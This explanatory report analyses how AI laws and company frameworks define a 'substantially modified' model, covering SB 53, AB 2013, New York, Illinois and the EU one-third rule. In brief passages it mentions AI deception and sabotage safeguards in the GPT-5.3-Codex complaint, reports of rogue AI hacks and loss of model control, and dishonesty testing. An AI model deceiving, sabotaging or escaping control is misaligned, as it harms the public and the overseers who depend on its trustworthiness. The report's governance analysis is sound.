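A large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its own framework. The act requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses its models, but doesn't set a minimum number of tests or require new tests for each modified version.

Suppose a framework requires a full assessment every six months and whenever the developer trains a new base model. Two months after an assessment, the developer releases an update that it accepts is a substantial modification. It must publish a report, but its framework didn't require a new assessment, so it has no new results to summarise and may not have used outside evaluators. The report may therefore contain only the basic information and the "other steps" the developer took under the framework, which could include deciding that the earlier assessment still applied.

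The developer would probably comply by stating that it had conducted no new assessment. That statement would be useful to readers, who could ask why a substantial modification didn't call for new tests. Leaving out the subject would be harder to defend, because the act requires large developers to include all four summaries.

The July wording would have made this outcome less likely, because it required developers to explain when a modification was large enough to call for both additional assessments and a report. But it could also have led a company that didn't want to repeat its tests to conclude that the modification was insubstantial and publish nothing. The enacted wording separates the two decisions, so a developer can owe a report even when it has decided not to test again.

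The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. If a developer has promised to carry out this review before every deployment, its report on an update should at least summarise the review.

### Penalties and enforcement

The act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Violations include failing to publish a compliant report, making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

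For a company with revenue above $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The July amendments also divided violations into tiers and gave developers 30 days to correct the least serious ones, such as unknowingly publishing a report late. The enacted act has no such grace period. The business groups objected in September that a developer could face a $1 million fine for a "paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

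If a large developer updated a model without publishing a report, the Attorney General could make two arguments. The first is that the developer failed to publish a required document, which means persuading a court that the modification was substantial. The second is that the developer broke its own framework, which requires showing only that the update met the test the developer had written. The second argument will usually be easier to make if the test is precise, which gives developers a reason to keep their tests vague.

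Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to publish a basic report, but the act sets no penalty for them. The Attorney General might still be able to use California's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that violate another statute. SB 53 states that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law.

The Attorney General appears not to have publicly sought SB 53 penalties over a missing report in 2026. The closest case is the state's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, announced in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the Attorney General had begun investigating OpenAI after the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. These allegations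 resemble violations that SB 53 penalises, but the complaint's caption cites only the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still play a part in the case through the unfair competition claim.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, which Wiener calls a mistake. As enacted, the act counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July drafts also included loss of control that damaged property. OpenAI wants California to amend the act to expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

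There also appears to be no official guidance on what "substantially modified" means, and the act doesn't give any agency the power to define the phrase by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the Department of Technology's annual review makes the act's definitions adaptable, but the review doesn't cover this phrase. The Department could recommend a different compute threshold without changing the test for updates.

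Outsiders will find it hard to detect a missing report because they can rarely tell how much an update changed a model. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can detect one more easily, and the act protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred and tell the Attorney General. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of these employees' reports each year, which may give the first indication of whether developers are releasing substantial updates without the required document.

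## How developers define a substantial modification in their own frameworks

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to describe how it decides whether a modified model needs a new report. Of four frameworks that large companies published in 2026, only Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April, specifies when an update requires a public document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, has rules on updates, but only for a European document. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February, defines substantial fine-tuning, but only to decide when Microsoft should run internal tests. The framework that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June has no criteria for deciding whether a modified model needs a new report.

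| Developer | Test for a substantial modification | Who applies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Substantially more compute than the last version with a report, a risk threshold crossed, or changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | A public preparedness report |
| OpenAI | None for California. For models under the EU AI Act: whether something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks | Not specified | An updated Model Report |
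| Microsoft | None for public reports. Fine-tuning counts as substantial above a third of the base model's compute | Not specified | An internal assessment |
| xAI | None | Not specified | Optional tests, which may lead to an updated evaluation report |

### Frameworks with no test for California

OpenAI describes its document as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. Section 4 treats SB 53's transparency report and the EU's Model Report as one report, but gives rules for updating it only for models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update the report for these models if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for considering the model's risks acceptable. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

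OpenAI could argue that this is its test for California too, since it generally offers the same models in both places. But following the European rule wouldn't always satisfy SB 53, because OpenAI updates a Model Report after completing a risk assessment, while a California report is due by the time the developer deploys the modified model.

OpenAI checks every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If the check fell just after OpenAI had released a substantially modified model and three weeks before it planned to release a more capable one, OpenAI could leave the Model Report unchanged, but SB 53 would already have required a transparency report on the modified model.

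OpenAI's framework mentions the release of an updated model only as a possible occasion for "lighter-touch" tests. OpenAI "may from time to time" run these to decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report. xAI has almost the same provision. It promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and says it may run smaller tests when it releases an updated model. Both companies probably adapted this wording from the EU's Code of Practice, which xAI cites.

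OpenAI and xAI also promise to evaluate models before deploying them. Neither explains when an updated version needs these evaluations, so readers can't tell whether a point release will get the full set of evaluations, lighter tests or none.

The lack of a test may itself violate SB 53, because the act requires a framework to describe how the developer decides that a modification is substantial. OpenAI has a better defence than xAI, since it could present section 4 as its method, while xAI would have to rely on a list of optional tests. xAI (2025) stated in its previous framework that it complied with SB 53, but that version had no test for modified models either. xAI said only that it might share benchmark results after "new major releases".

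In July 2026, OpenAI edited the web page that introduces its framework, but ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company documents, recorded only formatting changes.

### Meta's comparison with the last report

Meta promises to publish a preparedness report, which covers its risk assessment, test results and safeguards, when it releases a model that it has pre-trained from scratch. It also promises one for an update to a released model if:

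- the update involves a substantial increase in compute over the total used for the last version with a published report;
- the model has crossed a relevant risk threshold; or
- significant changes materially increase the model's capabilities in areas relevant to catastrophic risk.

Meta's compute criterion accounts for small updates that add up, because Meta measures from the last version it reported on. Suppose Meta reported on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and then released four updates that each added 2 × 10^25. Each update would add at most 10% to the training compute of the version before it, but the fourth would have 40% more than the model in the report. However, Meta gives no figure for "substantial", so even a 40% increase may not qualify.

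The criterion on capabilities also covers changes outside the weights. Meta's examples include code-execution tools, agent scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out long tasks) and new kinds of input, such as audio. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether adding a tool modifies a model, so Meta may have promised more than the law requires. Meta also promises to update an existing report promptly if circumstances materially alter its risk assessment. One example is a move from closed deployment to open release, which need not change the model.

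Meta is less strict about timing. It sometimes releases a new version to a limited share of users first, for example in an A/B test to compare how two groups respond to different versions. If the new version is reasonably likely to be more capable in catastrophic risk areas, Meta does a preliminary assessment before the limited release, but publishes the report with the wider release.

That may be too late under SB 53, although Meta could argue that an A/B test is an evaluation and so not a deployment. A court might disagree, since the users are ordinary customers who may not know they are taking part. Meta also applies its list of criteria "as appropriate", which gives it more discretion to decide that an update doesn't need a report.

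### Microsoft's one-third threshold

Microsoft screens its most advanced models with "leading indicator" tests. These measure general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, that may be precursors of dangerous ones. Microsoft runs the tests on every model covered by frontier AI laws such as SB 53, and on any model, including another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used for the base model. The EU's guidance on changes to other companies' models uses the same fraction.

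This is a high threshold for an update. For a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 4 × 10^25, and many point releases probably use much less compute.

When Microsoft modifies another company's model, whether the change counts as substantial can also depend on what that company chooses to publish. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, it assumes 10^25 operations, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10^24. This is a cautious way to handle missing information, but it can give odd results. Suppose Microsoft fine-tunes a model with 5 × 10^24 operations. If the developer has disclosed a total of 10^26, the fine-tuning is far below the threshold of 3.3 × 10^25. If the developer has disclosed nothing, the same fine-tuning counts as substantial.

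The one-third threshold matters mainly for models that the laws don't cover, because Microsoft retests covered models at least every six months anyway. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, which Microsoft repeats if the deployed model's risk profile materially changes. Executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy the model, and Microsoft publishes information about its capabilities, evaluations and risk rating. The framework doesn't specify when Microsoft would need to publish new information for a modified version.

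### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Several developers had voluntary safety policies before SB 53, and some now keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the act and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

The announcement describes the compliance framework's risk tiers, safeguards and incident procedures, but not its test for a substantial modification. It also proposes a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but does not define that phrase.

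Anthropic revised the compliance framework in March, June and July 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces the changelog, whose entries cover risk tiers, capability thresholds and terminology, but not the treatment of modified models. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal where it publishes the framework, so readers can't check whether the changelog is complete.

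OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says a new document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

The division matters because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, not for breaking every policy it publishes. The Attorney General will find it harder to enforce a promise to reassess each updated model if the developer makes it in a voluntary policy but leaves it out of its legal framework. The prohibition on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply, but the Attorney General would have to prove a different violation.

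Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's main public policy, in April 2026. The framework focuses on the capability levels at which models could pose severe risks, and describes protocols for detecting when models reach these levels "throughout the model lifecycle". The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new governance section as thin and the policy as still reliant on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

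METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including Amazon and Nvidia. Zhu's September 2026 collection contains only one version of each of these two companies' policies, both from February 2025. California enacted SB 53 seven months later, so neither company could have written that version to meet the act's requirement on modified models. If either is a large frontier developer, it would need a framework that meets this requirement.

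### Earlier triggers with numbers

Some voluntary policies used to have more precise triggers than the frameworks developers now publish for legal purposes. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this test if it had at least four times the effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in training methods, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

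The six-month limit was more useful for point releases, because a developer can improve a model several times without coming near a fourfold increase. With the limit, it still couldn't put off a new assessment indefinitely. Anthropic wrote the trigger to decide when to test a model, not when to publish a report, but SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to use a similar rule for both.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and the policy now provides for periodic Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) sets rules for their timing, contents and external review. Periodic reports have the advantage of coming due even if the developer considers every update since the last report minor. But they can describe an update only after people have begun to use it, unless the developer times a report to coincide with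 the update's release.

The South Korean company Naver had a comparable rule in its 2024 policy, which aimed for an evaluation every three months, or sooner if a model's performance had increased sixfold. According to Zhu, Naver replaced this in July 2026 with criteria based on context, use and impact. Zhu finds that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their triggers and thresholds when they revised their policies. For example, xAI had required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK before deploying a model, but its June 2026 framework has only a qualitative standard. Microsoft did the opposite when it added its one-third figure.

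Readers may not learn of such changes from the developer's own explanation. Zhu examined 392 material changes in eight revisions for which the developer had published an account of what was new. The accounts omitted 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they gave the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They left 70% of the changes that weakened commitments wholly or partly unexplained, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

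These figures depend on judgements about which changes are material and how clearly an account describes them. Zhu used language models to help classify the changes, and no other person coded them independently. The second coders were also language models, and their classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. The overall pattern held, but the exact percentages are less certain.

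SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but the justification can be general. A company could narrow its test for modified models and explain only that it had updated its procedures to reflect experience. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for the largest, version 3.0.

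### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer that puts a test in its legal framework must follow that test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own rules when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place before the release.

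OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber capability could also work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

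The Attorney General's office told Fortune it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action on the complaint since.

OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, but a developer could use the same defence to justify releasing a modified model without a report. If Meta released an update with 40% more compute and no report, it could say it had always taken a "substantial" increase to mean a doubling. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That standard is reasonable, because a clarification published with the disputed model is poor evidence of what the company meant when it wrote the rule.

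Outsiders would also find it harder to make such a complaint about a modification test. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's announced risk rating with a rule OpenAI had published. To show that an update met Meta's compute criterion, the group would need the training compute of both versions, which developers rarely disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

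OpenAI has since split its policies between two documents, which would complicate a similar case today. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't repeat the disputed rule on misalignment safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that the rule is now voluntary. The Attorney General could respond that the new document refers to the Preparedness Framework and states that the two together describe OpenAI's practices. A court would have to decide whether that reference makes the older policy part of the legal framework.

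### Whether developers should write the test

The main argument for letting developers define a substantial modification is that they know more than lawmakers about what has changed. A developer has the training records and test results for both versions, and can judge whether a new tool matters for a particular model. Anthropic also argues that transparency laws should let standards adapt as best practices emerge, and shouldn't lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense. Its own experience gives this some support, since it replaced the approach in version 2.0 of its policy after 16 months. Lawmakers would have found it much harder to change a compute figure in a statute.

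Meta's criteria show what this freedom can achieve, since they cover new tools as well as updates that accumulate between reports.

Critics doubt that most developers will use the freedom in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that company frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can adopt any safety plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

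The need for flexibility is a strong reason to let developers choose their own criteria, but it doesn't justify publishing none. OpenAI and xAI have kept their discretion without explaining how they will use it, so the public benefits little from their expertise. Vague criteria are a smaller problem than missing ones, because a court can at least ask whether the developer applied them reasonably and consistently.

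California could require more without choosing a compute figure. For example, the Legislature could require developers to compare each update with the last version they reported on, as Meta does for compute, and to name the person who decides whether a new report is due. Developers would still choose which changes to measure, but they could no longer avoid a report by dividing a large change into small ones.

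## Update rules in California's training-data law, New York and Illinois

California defines a substantial modification in Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a separate law from SB 53. AB 2013, enacted in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and to do so again when they substantially modify a system. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that largely copy SB 53, including its undefined phrase "substantially modified".

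| Law | Wording for an update | Definition | Covered models | Document | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | "Substantial modification" | An update that materially changes functionality or performance | Public generative AI systems released since 2022, whatever their compute | Summary of training data | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | "Substantially modified version" | None | Models above 10^26 operations | Transparency report | 1 January 2027 |
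| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | "Substantially modified version" | None | Models above 10^26 operations | Transparency report, with machine-readable risk summaries | 1 January 2027 |

### California's training-data law

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The definition expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Developers must still judge what counts as a material change, but they know to compare the system's functionality and performance before and after the update. SB 53 doesn't specify what to compare.

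AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it applies to every Claude model that Californians can use, including those that Jared Kaplan says fell below SB 53's compute threshold. It also applies to a start-up's small image generator if Californians can use it. The law exempts only systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

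The law also covers "systems" and "services", so a change outside the weights can qualify. Giving a chatbot a tool for filling in web forms, for example, arguably changes its functionality. But the required document covers only data, so if the new tool involves no new data, the developer could probably leave its existing page unchanged.

The developer must post the documentation before it makes the modified system available, even if it doesn't announce the update. The documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets that must cover:

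- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether any of it is protected by copyright, trademark or patent.
- **Contents:** the number and types of data points, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- **Use:** how the data serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or processed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.
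- **Dates:** when the data was collected, whether collection is continuing, and when the developer first used each dataset.

The law counts testing and validation as training, so datasets that the developer used only for those purposes belong in the summary too.

AB 2013's disclosure rule for synthetic data partly fills a gap in SB 53. A small model distilled from a frontier model may not need a transparency report under SB 53, but its developer must disclose under AB 2013 that it used synthetic data. The developer doesn't have to publish any safety results.

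Developers can write the summary so that it needs few changes. They may give general ranges for the number of data points and estimates for datasets that keep growing. A page that describes public web text and notes that collection is continuing could stay accurate through several updates. The act doesn't require developers to date their postings, keep old versions or mark what has changed, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the developer reviewed the page for the latest update. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies working to comply.

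AB 2013 sets no penalty and doesn't name an enforcer. The Attorney General would probably have to rely on the unfair competition law to enforce it, as with smaller developers under SB 53.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, three days before it took effect. In Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), xAI argues that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Its trade-secret argument has some force for companies that update often, because a series of detailed postings could show competitors when a company began using a new kind of data. But the act asks for a summary, and a developer can keep much of that detail out of it.

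On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and did not rule the law constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026).

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Outside groups filed briefs on 22 July, including the Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argued that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems. CAIDP expected a decision later in the year. Unless the appeals court blocks the law, developers must keep following it.

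### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The original version did not require a transparency report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act requires one modelled on California's. From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Its contents are the same as in California, and a system card can serve as the report.

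The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't define the phrase. Like California, New York requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has been modified enough to need a report. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" this, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A framework with no test for modified models, such as xAI's from June 2026, will be harder to defend in New York.

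Section 1429 of New York's act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt regulations to implement the act, a power California has not given to any agency. The office could probably use this power to define "substantially modified", for example by setting a compute threshold or by requiring developers to compare each update with the last version they reported on. It may also consider additional publication requirements, such as a short notice for smaller updates.

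The act doesn't require the office to do any of this, and the office is still small. It got its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration for large frontier developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Registration rules could also require new filings for model updates. Large developers must file a statement that identifies their owners and contacts and includes any other information the office requires. They must renew it every two years or whenever the information materially changes. If the office asked for a list of models in service, a developer might have to renew its statement each time it released a new version, even if the update was too small to need a transparency report.

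New York's penalties, like California's, apply only to large developers, but the maximum rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one. If a company released five substantially modified models without reports, and each missing report counted as a violation, it could owe up to $13 million in New York and $5 million in California.

StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more power to scrutinise how companies develop models. Illinois already requires independent audits.

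### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require annual independent audits of large developers.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the report on a modified model in almost the same words as the California and New York laws. It doesn't define "substantially modified" either, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The state's emergency management agency administers much of the act but appears to have no general power to make rules, so it probably can't issue a binding definition.

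Illinois's requirement for transparency reports takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, because its subsection has no date of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists transparency reports among the duties "beginning January 1, 2028", but the act attaches that date to frameworks and audits.

During 2027, therefore, Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models but will not require developers to publish a test for deciding which modifications are substantial. This may matter little in practice, because California and New York will require the same companies to publish such a test.

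Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A system card may contain the summaries, but the act doesn't exempt system cards from the format rule. The act doesn't define "machine-readable", so a developer that publishes its cards only as PDFs may need to add a structured data file.

The audits could help most with detecting missing reports. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the section that contains the reporting duty. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include compute records and test results for successive versions of a model that outsiders rarely have. The auditor must describe any material deviations, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within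 30 days of receiving it.

However, with no definition to apply, an auditor will probably check whether the developer followed the test in its own framework. If that test is vague, the auditor will have little to check.

### A coding variant under the three laws

Suppose a large developer has a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The developer fine-tunes a copy on code, using another 10^24 operations, and releases the result in February 2027 as a separate coding model.

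Under AB 2013, if the fine-tuning materially improved the model's coding, which was presumably the aim, the developer must post accurate documentation before the release, whatever the size of the fine-tuning run. The documentation would have to cover the new code datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material and when the developer first used them. It would also have to cover the original model's data, because the developer used that to train the variant too.

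In New York, the developer must first decide whether the variant is a frontier model. Its total of 1.51 × 10^26 operations is high enough, but a frontier model must also be a foundation model, which the act defines as "designed for generality of output". The developer could argue that a coding model is too specialised, but this argument would be weak if the variant could still hold a conversation and write essays.

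The developer must next decide whether the modification is substantial. The fine-tuning added less than 1% to the training compute, so a test based only on compute would probably not require a report. A test based on dangerous capabilities might require one, since a model that writes better software may also be better at finding and exploiting security flaws. The developer could avoid this decision by treating the variant as a new frontier model, but would then have to publish a report however small the change.

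The developer would face the same questions in Illinois. If Illinois required a report, the developer would also have to make the risk summaries machine-readable. If it released the variant in 2028 without a report, an auditor could review that decision.

The results differ more if a start-up makes the variant from downloaded weights. AB 2013 treats anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use as a developer, so the start-up must document its code datasets. It does not have to document the original model's data, because the act covers data "used by the developer".

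Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use other companies' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under New York's act. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the start-up may not fit that description. But the act, like SB 53, refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up used only a hundredth of the threshold. Illinois omits those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The start-up could still argue that this means its own compute, but the text would support that reading less.

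### Federal action

The federal government does not appear to have removed any of these duties as of early December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court.

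Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

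Congress doesn't appear to have passed either. If it passed one, the effect on update documents would depend on which state laws the act overrode and whether it had its own rule for modified models. If it overrode the frontier laws and had no such rule, the risk information in system cards would become voluntary again, at least under American law. AB 2013 might survive if Congress overrode only laws on catastrophic risk.

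The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments and can't override state law. A company that keeps them must still publish any report that a state requires for a modified model.

Illinois could accept a federal standard in place of its own even if Congress never overrides state law. Its emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions, and a developer that follows one can count as complying with the Illinois act. The conditions include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, but no explicit requirement to report on modified models. A developer following a designated standard might therefore argue that it no longer has to report on updates, even if the standard doesn't require such reports. The agency could prevent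 this by refusing to designate a standard that lacks this requirement, since the act also requires the standard to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. The Accord's voluntary commitments probably wouldn't qualify, though later federal guidance based on them might. New York lets federal standards replace only its incident-reporting rules, so its duty to report on modified models would remain.

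## The EU's one-third rule for changing someone else's model

American state laws leave it unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must report on the result. The European Commission has tried to settle the question with the one-third rule in its guidelines. Under this rule, a downstream modifier (a company that changes another company's general-purpose model) can become the provider of the modified model and have to document its changes.

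The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025 and doesn't appear to have revised them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, because the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the 2025 text.

### The legal test and the fraction

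The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Sun and colleagues point to two provisions that together suggest this can happen. Recital 97 mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. Neither provision sets a minimum size for the change.

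The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if its work leads to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is the legal test. Because it is hard to apply, the guidelines add an indicative criterion:

compute used for the modification ÷ training compute of the original model > 1/3

Because the criterion is only indicative, a company could in principle use more than a third of the original compute without becoming a provider, or become one with much less. The European Commission is less flexible in its general FAQ, where it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when their changes use more than a third of the original compute.

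The training compute a company counts depends on the original model. If the original model has no systemic risk, the company counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. If it does, the company also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data it discards. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten would then count the compute used to generate all 100. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, a wide margin for a modification close to the threshold.

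It can also be unclear who made the modification. Many companies fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API and never hold the weights. The Commission would decide these cases individually and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. The original developer might therefore count as the modifier even though a customer chose the fine-tuning data.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these aren't enough.

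### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier may be unable to find out how much compute the original developer used. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold instead:

- **Original model with systemic risk:** a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- **Any other general-purpose model:** a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

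These fallbacks are usually stricter than one third of the original model's actual compute, because most models in each group used more compute than the fallback assumes. For example, if the original model has no systemic risk and took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a modifier that knows this figure can use up to 2.1 × 10^24, while the threshold is 63 times lower for one that doesn't.

A customer can therefore become a provider because the developer keeps its training compute secret. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for the two companies to divide responsibility by contract. A customer planning a large modification would benefit from asking for the licence to state the compute figure. The problem is smaller with open-weight models, because a modifier can estimate the training compute if the developer has published the number of training tokens.

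### What the modifier must document

| Duty | Original model without systemic risk | Original model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Covers the modification only | Covers the modification only |
| Copyright policy | Covers the data used for the modification | Covers the data used for the modification |
| Public summary of training content | Covers the data used for the modification | Covers the data used for the modification |
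| EU representative, for companies outside the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes, within two weeks |
| Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

For most modifiers, these duties are fairly light. Recital 109 of the act gives the example of adding information about the changes and new data sources to the original developer's documentation. A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the training summary, provided the model has no systemic risk.

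The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when it exceeds the threshold or knows that it will, which may be before training starts.

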